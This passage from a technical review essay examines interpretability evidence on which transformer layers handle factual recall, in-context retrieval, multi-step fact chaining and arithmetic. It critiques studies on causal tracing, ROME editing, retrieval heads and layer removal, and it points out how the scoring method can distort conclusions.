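| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, feed-forward blocks matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues suspect that information can bypass a blocked attention part, so they ran a third test that zeroed the outputs of five adjacent layers. In the Qwen models, zeroing early attention sharply reduced the number of plausible answers among the model's 50 most likely tokens. They conclude that Qwen recalls facts mainly through early attention, but the second test suggests that feed-forward blocks also play a large role. There were exceptions within model families. Llama-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen in the third test, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent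 results.

All three tests point to early layers, even where their results differ on which part of the layer matters. But the tests intervene only at the subject's last token, where Geva and colleagues had also found the early step, so they don't show whether the newer models extract the answer in their upper layers, as GPT-2 XL does.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats W, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, as a memory that returns the value v = Wk for a key k. To make the model believe that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the editor finds a key k\* that represents "Pierre Curie" and a value v\* that makes the model answer "medicine". The new matrix is

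W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives v\*, as required. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is there to limit the damage to other facts. If C were the identity matrix, every key at right angles to k\* would return the same value as before.

After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at about layer 18, close to the layer where the tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that tracing had located where the model stores its facts.

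Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, objected that this agreement holds only for averages over many facts. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit to the same fact at that layer. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

success = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

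At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. It should have been positive if tracing located facts correctly. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other models, editing methods and measures of success. The high scores are also a problem for Meng and colleagues' argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer does not show that the fact was stored there.

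A possible explanation is that an edit only has to add a vector to the residual stream strong enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute, so it can work without overwriting the stored fact.

Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In a task designed to resemble tracing, the edit had to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Tracing predicted success in this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

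Later work has answered this objection only in part. Geva and colleagues cite it as a motivation for their 2023 study, and their three steps help explain it. If recall passes through many layers, an edit can interfere with it in many places. But this explanation does not make tracing a better guide to editing. Choe and colleagues argue that location should still matter, and that edits to Qwen models should target attention. Their experiments do not test that advice, because they blocked and restored components without editing any weights.

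Many editing methods continued to rely on tracing. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), ROME and three successors build on the finding that early and middle feed-forward blocks recall facts. In *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) edited such blocks to erase facts, which in one test came from a set of 332,036. They found that changing these weights can also affect performance on reasoning tasks, and concluded that the blocks are critical for both recall and reasoning. They hope to separate the two abilities by choosing the right changes within a block, rather than by assigning each ability its own layers.

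### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the attention heads that copy answers from the prompt. They used the same kind of needle test as Lin and colleagues, with questions whose answers appeared only in the needle. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day.

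Here too, a head counts as copying a needle token if it gives that token its greatest weight as the model produces it. The head's score is

score = (needle tokens the head copied) / (all needle tokens)

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1.

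Only 3% to 6% of heads met this standard in the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models tested, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Further training barely changed which heads met it. Heads' scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with their scores in versions derived from it, such as a chat model.

The score shows only where a head attends, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads. With the top 50 masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. As more of the strongest heads were masked, models first left out parts of the needle and then invented fluent but wrong answers, such as going to the beach instead of eating a sandwich in the park.

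The effects on other tasks help separate copying from recall. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, masking retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. Masking made little difference on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or MuSiQue (multi-step questions) when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, masking the same heads caused large losses because the model failed to retrieve information from the question. Those losses alone could wrongly suggest that the heads do the reasoning.

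The immediate answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A model of that size probably solves few GSM8K problems without writing out steps, so its score has little room to fall. The MMLU result is more informative because many MMLU questions test recall.

More recently, researchers have kept the scoring rule but changed how they interpret it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a paper on improving how models handle long texts, still starts from Wu and colleagues' definition of retrieval heads. But Lin and colleagues' finding that the copying heads change from step to step suggests that a fixed list of heads misses much of the process. Wu and colleagues had already seen some of this variation. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads were active in every test, but weaker heads responded only to certain words.

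It is harder to say at what depth these heads lie. Wu and colleagues plot the scores by layer and head, but their main conclusions concern how few heads there are and how stable they remain. The correlation between scores in different model families was below 0.1, but this does not suggest that each family has its retrieval heads at different depths, because the comparison is between individual heads. If 5% of the heads in each of two models were retrieval heads, all at random positions in the same half of the layers, the correlation would still be only about 0.05.

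The task sets a minimum depth for retrieval. In layer 0, each vector represents only its own token and perhaps its position. A head there has no information linking "Dolores" to the answer, because no earlier head has brought in information from the surrounding words. Some preparation must therefore happen in layers before the heads that copy, and the retrieval score does not measure it. There is no similar maximum depth, since a head in any later layer can still add the copied token to the output.

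### Do recall and copying share a depth?

Factual recall and in-context retrieval end similarly, with attention heads moving the answer to the last position. In-context retrieval copies an answer that is already in the prompt, whereas recall first needs feed-forward blocks, and in some models early attention, to add information about the subject that the prompt does not contain. The evidence for this early step is fairly consistent across model families, though the size of the peak depends on the method.

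The later steps of recall and copying may overlap in depth, but existing measurements cannot settle this. The range for recall, layers 24 to 45, comes from GPT-2 XL, while the work on retrieval heads used other models and a different measure. Masking the copying heads left immediate MMLU answers almost intact, so recall and copying probably rely on largely different heads, but those heads can still lie in the same layers. The only difference in depth that these studies support is the early step in recall. The claim that "retrieval happens in the lower layers" therefore describes only part of recall and is unproven for copying.

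## At what depth does a model combine facts and calculate?

Recalling a single fact in GPT-2 XL spans much of the network's depth, from feed-forward blocks in the lower layers to attention heads well above the middle. A question that chains two facts is harder to answer within the available layers, because the model cannot begin the second recall until it has the result of the first.

### Two facts in sequence

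In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. The prompt mentions neither of them.

The researchers built 82,020 such queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that each model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the "Imagine" query for any model that also said "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". For each of six Llama and Pythia models, they sampled queries that the model answered correctly and queries that it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately. The samples contained 172 to 656 queries.

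To find out where Lennon emerges, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that decodes an internal state by having the model generate text from it. They ran the model on a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in "x", and replaced the state at "x" with the state at "Imagine" from the first run. If the model then continued with "John Lennon", they counted the state as containing Lennon. They tried every layer as the source and every layer as the destination. They also used the method at the original prompt's last token, "is", to look for Yoko Ono.

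The table gives average layers for the correctly answered queries, along with each layer's depth as a share of the model's total. The last column shows the layer where a feed-forward block at the last token first had the answer as its own top prediction.

| Model (layers) | Lennon readable at "Imagine" | Ono readable at "is" | Feed-forward block predicts Ono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (28%) | 16.2 (51%) | 25.2 (79%) |
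| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) | 33.1 (83%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) | 27.8 (87%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) | 68.0 (85%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) | 20.5 (64%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) | 22.4 (62%) |

In all six models, Lennon becomes readable before Ono. Biran and colleagues also looked for the layers where information passes from "Imagine" to the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two positions. In every model, the average layer for this transfer fell between those for Lennon and Ono. One would expect this order if the model works in two steps.

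The paper places the second recall in the "mid-upper layers", but on average the answer, Ono, becomes readable between 38% and 51% of the way up, which is around the middle or below it. The feed-forward blocks start to predict this answer much later. The depth of the second recall depends on whether we count it as complete when the answer becomes readable or when the model starts turning it into output.

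The averages also come from different sets of queries. The researchers found Lennon at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered queries and Ono at the last token in 71% to 86%. Patchscopes may also place a recall at too early a layer. If a state from layer 8 enters the second run at layer 2, it passes through all the later layers, which could complete a recall that the original run had only prepared. An answer of "John Lennon" shows that the state is enough for the model to identify him, but the original run may not have done so by layer 8.

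Two-step answers also seem to reach the output through different components than single facts do. In Geva and colleagues' single-fact experiments on GPT-2 XL, the model's answer was the top token more than twice as often for attention as for feed-forward blocks. In all six models that Biran and colleagues tested on two-step questions, it was the top token more often for feed-forward blocks than for attention. The two studies used different models and counting rules, so this comparison is only suggestive.

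### Recalls that come too late

A model may fail to combine two facts that it can recall separately. Biran and colleagues suggest that, when completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model sometimes identifies John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his wife. They tested this with back-patching. The experimenter records the state at one token in, say, layer 20, reruns the same prompt, and inserts that state at the same token in layer 5, so the information passes through layers 5 to 20 a second time.

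Back-patching at "Imagine" corrected 32% (Llama 2 13B) to 66% (Pythia 6.9B) of the queries that the models had answered incorrectly. At the last token, it corrected 36% to 62%.

These rates count a query as corrected if any combination of source and destination layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of the failures would appear corrected. The paper's main text gives no baseline for accidental successes. However, the success rate depended on which layers were used. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the last token worked best when it moved states from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts.

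Back-patching also gives the model more layers to work with, so a success does not show that the missing fact is stored only in the lower layers. Biran and colleagues mention both explanations. They do not propose the method for practical use, since nobody can tell in advance which layers to choose, and they expect a written chain of thought to work far better. Once the model has written "John Lennon", it can start the second recall from the first layer.

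They also report that in failed queries Lennon generally emerged later and information left "Imagine" earlier. Lennon emerged later in four models but slightly earlier in the other two. The difference for "Imagine" was larger. In Llama 3 70B, information left it at layer 20 on average in failed queries and at layer 29 in correct ones. Some of this gap may come from how the attention-blocking test was scored. For a correct query, blocking attention had to make the model lose the right answer, but for a failed query any change in the generated text counted, which made the test easier to pass.

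A benchmark would count these as reasoning failures, since the model has learned both facts. If Biran and colleagues are right, many of them occur because the model recalls a fact too late. Apart from the two recalls, the only operation they identify is moving information from "Imagine" to the last token.

This matters for any layer map based on two-step questions. Suppose that disabling layers 14 to 17 of a 32-layer model made it fail two-step questions, but it could still answer single-fact questions. Those layers would look like a reasoning stage, even if they only recalled the second fact.

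### Swapping Texas for California

Being able to read Lennon from a state does not prove that the model uses him to find Yoko Ono. Stronger evidence that a model uses an intermediate fact comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

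The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the answer must have depended on the intermediate fact, the state. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Claude therefore used the intermediate fact and a simple association between the two cities at the same time. Biran and colleagues' filter was meant to exclude queries that a model can answer by association alone.

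The Dallas example shows the order of the steps more clearly than their depth. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give a rough idea of the depth. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the state in layer l, at position t, affects the final layer's state at the same or a later position t′:

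J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

They average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. They then multiply a state by J(l), normalise the result and multiply it by the model's final matrix. This gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Many earlier studies applied the final matrix directly to the state, which assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same words. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers.

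In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Higher up, they included concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, such as "halfway" and "done" while the model was counting to five. In the last few layers, they switched to the next token. In their commentary on this work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) therefore refer to "a band of intermediate layers".

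The lowest third of layers could still hold intermediate results, even though the Jacobian lens produces noise there. Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues could read the intermediate result Lennon about a third of the way up their models or earlier. Patchscopes can place a result too early because the model continues to process the copied state, while the Jacobian lens can miss a result whose form in one prompt differs from the average over many prompts. The two studies also used different models, so their findings do not contradict each other.

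When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these word-like contents, Claude still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it did poorly at more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve these contents. A double dissociation would also require a matching intervention that damages recall and spares reasoning, and there is none. The result also distinguishes two kinds of content within the same layers, so it does not support dividing recall from reasoning by depth.

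### Addition and subtraction

Arithmetic seems a cleaner test of reasoning than a two-step question, because a model can calculate a sum it has never seen. In 2023, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan studied arithmetic with causal mediation analysis, a family of methods that includes activation patching. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, summarise the result as attention carrying the relevant information to the last token, where feed-forward blocks produce the answer.

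Baeumel and colleagues studied the intermediate steps of arithmetic in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model whose layers they number up to 44. They used prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with numbers of at most 520 because the model represents each of these as a single token. They used the model's final matrix to convert the residual stream at the last token into a prediction twice in every layer, once after the attention part and once after the feed-forward part.

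After the attention parts of layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, 87% to 99% of the probability was on numbers. The first number in the sum was the top prediction after some attention part in 49% of the prompts, and the second in 45%, both around layer 21 on average. Neither was ever among the top predictions after a feed-forward part. For larger additions, the correct answer became likely only around layers 35 to 40, after the feed-forward parts, and its probability rose sharply in layer 44. For additions with numbers and results below 100, the correct answer appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34.

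The model therefore collects the numbers around the middle of the stack and forms the answer near the top. This fits the common claim better than the results on two-step questions do. But converting intermediate states through the final matrix can reveal information later than the model starts using it. The plus sign became readable at layer 37, where it was the top prediction in nearly all prompts. Baeumel and colleagues also replaced the attention output of single layers with the output from a matching subtraction, such as 78 − 62 instead of 78 + 62. In layer 14, this reduced the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%, so the sign was already affecting the calculation 23 layers before it became readable.

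There is a similar problem with the two numbers being added. In 64% of cases, only one of them was ever the top prediction, although the model answered 79% of the larger additions correctly. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model works like a function that takes one number as an explicit argument and holds the other in a less direct form, which it gradually transforms into the result. A simpler possibility is that their method misses one of the numbers. They acknowledge that further experiments are needed to confirm that the feed-forward blocks rely on the information that attention delivers.

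For comparison, the researchers also examined GPT-2 XL, which got 8% of the small additions right and none of the larger ones. Its predictions after the attention parts looked much like those after the feed-forward parts. The researchers consider a clear division between the two parts crucial for arithmetic. But they compared only one model that can add with one that cannot, so the division could equally be a by-product of greater size or better training.

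The model may recall small sums such as 4 + 5 instead of calculating them. That would explain why small results appear in earlier layers than large ones, but so would a single process that needs more layers for larger numbers. Even the small results appear in the upper half of the model's layers.

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) separates working out which calculation a word problem calls for, such as 36 + 47, from carrying it out. Without written steps, models were better at identifying the calculation than their final answers suggested, and chain of thought mainly helped them carry it out. The layers that work out which sum to do may therefore differ from those that compute it.

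### Heads that combine information

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tries to locate this more abstract kind of processing, mainly in Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers recorded the size of every attention head's output vector at each token the model generated while solving ten GSM8K problems. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two sizes at one token give about both sizes at the next, and split this information into several types.

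One type is available only from the two heads together. If someone tosses two coins, for example, neither coin alone reveals whether they match, but both together do. The composition score measures information that is of this kind at one token and still is at the next. The preservation score measures information that each head provides separately, as two thermometers in the same room would, and that remains shared at the next token. Each head's scores are averages over its pairings with all the others, and

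orientation = composition − preservation

Heads with high orientation scores were concentrated in the middle layers, while low-scoring heads were more common near the bottom and top. This is part of the paper's argument that abstract reasoning happens in the middle layers.

The scores depend only on the size of each head's output, not its content. A head that copies a digit at one token and a name at the next could produce outputs of equal size. The researchers calculated the scores only for mathematics problems and acknowledge that open-ended text remains untested. Because they did not compare the results with recall or ordinary prose, the pattern might reflect how heads interact in any text.

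A second experiment relates more closely to abstraction. The researchers wrote sequences that follow a rule such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. The probe did best in the middle layers, where a separate probe for the last visible word did worse. The researchers call this a "double dissociation", but the term here refers to what probes can read, not to what fails when someone disables a layer.

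The similarity (measured by CKA) between the two vocabularies' states also peaked in the middle layers. That test mixed three-word and four-word patterns, so the states could have matched partly because of pattern length. The probes used only four-word patterns, so their result is more convincing.

In one intervention, the researchers subtracted a layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. Removing contributions from the middle layers changed it the most. However, the measure does not adjust for the size of the contribution removed, and a change in a layer's output does not necessarily change the model's answer.

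They then disabled attention heads in order of their scores and tested the model on GSM8K. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell fastest when they removed the composition-oriented heads first, more slowly with random heads, and slowest with the preservation-oriented heads. This shows that the score identifies heads that matter for these problems. But the random heads came from every layer except the first and last, while the composition-oriented heads cluster in the middle. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the importance of middle layers in general, since GSM8K scores also fall when researchers remove whole layers. The experiment did not test recall, so it cannot show whether the composition-oriented heads are specific to reasoning.

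The paper reports the same broad pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, but the details vary considerably. In Qwen3-4B, the composition-oriented heads lie in the early to middle layers. They cover a wider range in Qwen3-14B and alternate with preservation-oriented heads in Llama-3.1-8B, while the pattern in Gemma is broad and noisy. In Qwen3-8B, scores based on the feed-forward blocks alone rise gradually towards the later middle layers. The researchers defend only the claim that the strongest signals lie away from the outermost layers. Many different patterns would fit that claim, so it does little to show where a particular model reasons.

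A written solution also mixes reasoning with copying and recall. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) divides these operations more finely, into eight types including recall, deduction and arithmetic, and follows them across the layers of three models.

### Fast and slow instructions

Yang and colleagues place reasoning in higher layers than this. In Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, they compared an instruction to answer immediately ("fast thinking") with one to reason first ("slow thinking"), and they base their conclusion on the decline in CKA scores in the higher layers. The attention outputs showed the same decline.

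The fast and slow instructions differ in much more than reasoning. The fast one requires a single letter from A to D, with no explanation or punctuation. The slow one is much longer and requires a "systematic long thinking process", followed by a polished solution. Qwen 7B's slow answers to the MMLU exam averaged 568 tokens. The higher layers might therefore differ because the model is preparing a different kind of output, whether or not it is reasoning.

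This could happen even though Yang and colleagues measured the states before the model had written anything. In their work on Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model trained as an assistant represents its reactions to a message, such as empathy or safety concerns, while still reading it. A model could represent just as early that its answer will be a single letter.

Fast answers probably also involve more than retrieval. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues added to mathematics questions a sentence claiming that a wrong option seemed correct. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell from 57% to 26% when it answered immediately, but only from 85% to 78% when it reasoned first. The immediate answers evidently depended on the prompt as well as on stored knowledge.

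A fairer comparison would vary the output and the reasoning separately. One instruction could ask for a single letter, and another could ask the model to copy out the question and options before giving the letter. If the states again diverged in the higher layers, the length and format of the output would be enough to explain the curve. Researchers could then compare the copying instruction with one that asks for the same amount of written reasoning. If those states also diverged clearly in the higher layers, that would be much better evidence that reasoning takes place there.

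## What happens to each ability when layers are removed?

Removing a whole layer is less precise than patching one state, but it shows how a model's benchmark scores change, so it directly tests the common claim's two predictions.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, ran this test on several tasks. They conclude that the lower layers hold most of a model's knowledge and retrieval ability, while reasoning depends heavily on the upper layers.

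### Lookup, everyday knowledge and mathematics

Song and colleagues' simplest task is key-value lookup, in which a model must return the value for a given key. The prompt usually lists the pairs in this kind of test, so it measures in-context retrieval, although the paper describes them as coming from "stored memory". LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Removing one of the first few lowered accuracy by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing any later layer made almost no difference.

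The older LLaMA-1 7B behaved somewhat differently. Removing one of its first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.6, but removing some middle layers, notably 8 and 10, also lowered it. Removing single heads in layer 8 reduced accuracy by up to 0.05.

In HellaSwag, which Song and colleagues treat as a knowledge task, the model picks the ending that best fits a description of an everyday situation. Here too, only the early layers mattered much, and removing some later layers raised the score slightly. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, the losses were much smaller but extended into the middle layers. Adding supporting evidence to the prompt for science questions made LLaMA-3.1-8B more accurate and less sensitive to missing layers, especially middle and upper ones.

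The results differed on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, wrote out its solutions after seeing one or four solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell by more than 0.5 at the worst layers, and removing layer 6, 23 or 35 caused some of the largest losses. The pattern was similar with one example and with four.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest loss | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
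| Key-value lookup | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.8 | First few layers |
| Key-value lookup | LLaMA-1 7B | Likelihood | 0.6 | First two layers, some middle ones |
| HellaSwag | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the measure | Early layers |
| MathQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the measure | Early and middle layers |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | Generation | Over 0.5 | Layers such as 6, 23 and 35 |
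| GSM8K | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Generation | 0.6 or more | Lower and middle layers |

### Two ways of scoring the same question

Another experiment in the same paper shows why the scoring column matters. Song and colleagues removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models on MMLU in different ways. Under likelihood scoring, the test program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and counts the question as correct if the right option has the highest probability. Under generation scoring, the model writes its own answer, and the program checks it.

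Removing the earliest layers was the only change that lowered accuracy much under likelihood scoring, but under generation scoring, removing middle and deep layers also lowered it substantially. The questions and models were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers appeared to matter.

Suppose a model with layers removed gives the correct option, A, a probability of 0.04, options B, C and D lower probabilities, and the word "The" a probability of 0.5. Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, so the answer counts as correct. If the model has to write its answer instead, it will probably start with "The" and may never reach a usable answer.

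Song and colleagues scored lookup by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, which weakens their comparison of retrieval and reasoning. Lookup scores fell only when early layers were removed, as MMLU scores do under likelihood scoring. GSM8K scores also fell when middle and upper layers were removed, as MMLU scores do under generation scoring. The difference that the researchers attribute to two abilities could therefore come largely from the two scoring methods. An experimenter would have to score both tasks both ways to separate the effect of the ability from the effect of the scoring method.

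MathQA comes closest to such a test because it is a mathematical task scored by likelihood. Song and colleagues report that removing early or middle layers lowers performance on it, but removing upper layers does not. This would be unexpected if the upper layers did the mathematics. However, the score may have had little room to fall, as with GSM8K problems answered without written steps.

Generation can also reveal damage when the questions require no mathematics. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models the same factual questions in multiple-choice and generation formats, before and after removing half of their weights. Of the questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly in both formats, it could afterwards answer 12% of those in English and 39% of those in Swahili only by multiple choice. The study removed individual weights rather than layers, so its results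 don't show how the damage depends on depth.

In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically fell from first place to third or fourth in the model's ranking. On a subset of the questions, the share for which the model's most probable answer was correct dropped from 46.9% to 37.8%. When the model had ten attempts at each question, the share it answered correctly at least once barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Much of the damage was therefore to the ranking of answers, and the model could often still produce the correct one.

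### What the last layer can contribute

Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B and one of the three whose removal hurt the model most on GSM8K. No later layer uses its output, so it can influence only the next token. It is therefore an unlikely place for a general reasoning stage, although it may well be essential for choosing that token correctly.

Song and colleagues also removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. Most removals made little or no difference, but removing any one of certain heads, which the researchers call reasoning heads, lowered the score by about 0.6. Removing a whole layer lowered it by about as much, which suggests that losing one of these heads already made most solutions fail, so removing more could hardly lower the score further. Removing a head needed to write digits or to end an answer properly would produce the same result. The paper does not report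 the obvious control, which is to remove these heads and have the model write answers to factual questions.

Layer 6 doesn't fit the common claim either, because it is only a sixth of the way up the model. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and a distilled version of it, trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K scores depended most on the shallow and middle layers. Song and colleagues describe the deeper layers of these two models as mainly stabilising the result. So their general claim that reasoning relies on deep layers fits Qwen3-8B better than the LLaMA models.

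### Critical layers for mathematics

The comparison is fairer when models write their answers on both kinds of task. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. They removed each layer in turn and tested the models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, answered without a supporting passage.

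A few layers mattered most for mathematics. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%. Layer 23 is about four fifths of the way up Qwen's 28 layers, while Llama's two layers are near the middle of its 32. The same layers mattered at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500.

Nepal and colleagues found no such layers for the factual questions. The largest losses were between 10% and 30%, and losses varied little from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialised layers but factual recall does not.

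Scoring is less likely to explain this result, but the two tasks still differ in two ways. A TriviaQA answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, while a mathematics answer needed the correct final value. Mathematics solutions also tend to be longer, and each extra token gives a damaged model another chance to make a mistake. The instructions reduce this difference in length for some models. For example, Nepal and colleagues told the base version of Llama to think step by step on both tasks, but told the Qwen models to answer trivia questions concisely.

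The results also provide only half of a double dissociation. Removing layer 23 hurts Qwen's mathematics far more than its recall, but removing a layer never hurts recall far more than mathematics. Removing the earliest layers cannot show a selective loss of recall, because the models then stop producing coherent text. In Llama, this happens when either of the first two layers is removed. The large lookup losses that Song and colleagues found in the first few layers of the same model may therefore reflect general failure rather than the loss of a retrieval stage.

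### Reasoning or arithmetic?

The damaged models' errors suggest that the critical layers have a narrower role, in carrying out the steps of a solution rather than choosing them. One GSM8K problem asks how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at a rate of 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a rate of 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division of 120 by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also set out a sensible plan but calculated 20/8 as 4.

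*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested arithmetic separately. It used 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the model gave the correct digit the highest probability among the ten digits. As in likelihood scoring, the model writes no solution. Removing layers near the middle still lowered Llama's accuracy substantially, and the drops roughly matched those on GSM8K. The scoring method therefore cannot explain all of the damage caused by removing layers beyond the early ones.

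Removing layers also affects some written tasks more than others. When the researchers removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, scores on both code writing and GSM8K fell sharply at certain layers. Summaries of news articles remained largely stable, except where a missing layer made the text itself break down. The comparison is limited because one small error, such as a wrong digit, makes a calculation fail but doesn't necessarily ruin a summary.

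In Qwen, removing layer 23 also sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets in code. The layer appeared to specialise in mathematics, but it is evidently needed for other exact operations too. The reading example suggests that it carries out a solution rather than planning it, so the name "reasoning layer" would be misleading.

Further training repaired only part of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained them on GSM8K solutions written by the intact versions. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the intact model. If removing the layers had mainly affected the format of the answers, this training should have fixed most of the problem. The remaining gap suggests that the models had lost some ability to calculate, although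 more training might restore more of it.

Nepal and colleagues tentatively explain why the critical layers matter. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their internal states and compared the groups at each layer with those at layer 0. The groups changed most around the critical layers for mathematics, but changed little for trivia. The researchers think these layers may be where a model relates different types of token, such as numbers and operators. They stress that the analysis is exploratory, and note that a trivia prompt contains fewer types of token to mix.

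### Do the same layers matter after further training?

Nepal and colleagues tested whether a layer map stays valid after further training. They compared four versions of each model: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, a distilled version, and one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Further training improved the models, but the critical layers for mathematics were largely the same in all four versions, and the flat pattern for trivia also persisted.

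Song and colleagues instead report that distillation spreads reasoning ability more evenly across the layers. They base this mainly on the finding that distilled LLaMA was slightly more robust when deeper layers were removed. Both teams found that the distilled model was still vulnerable to removing middle layers, so they disagree less than it seems.

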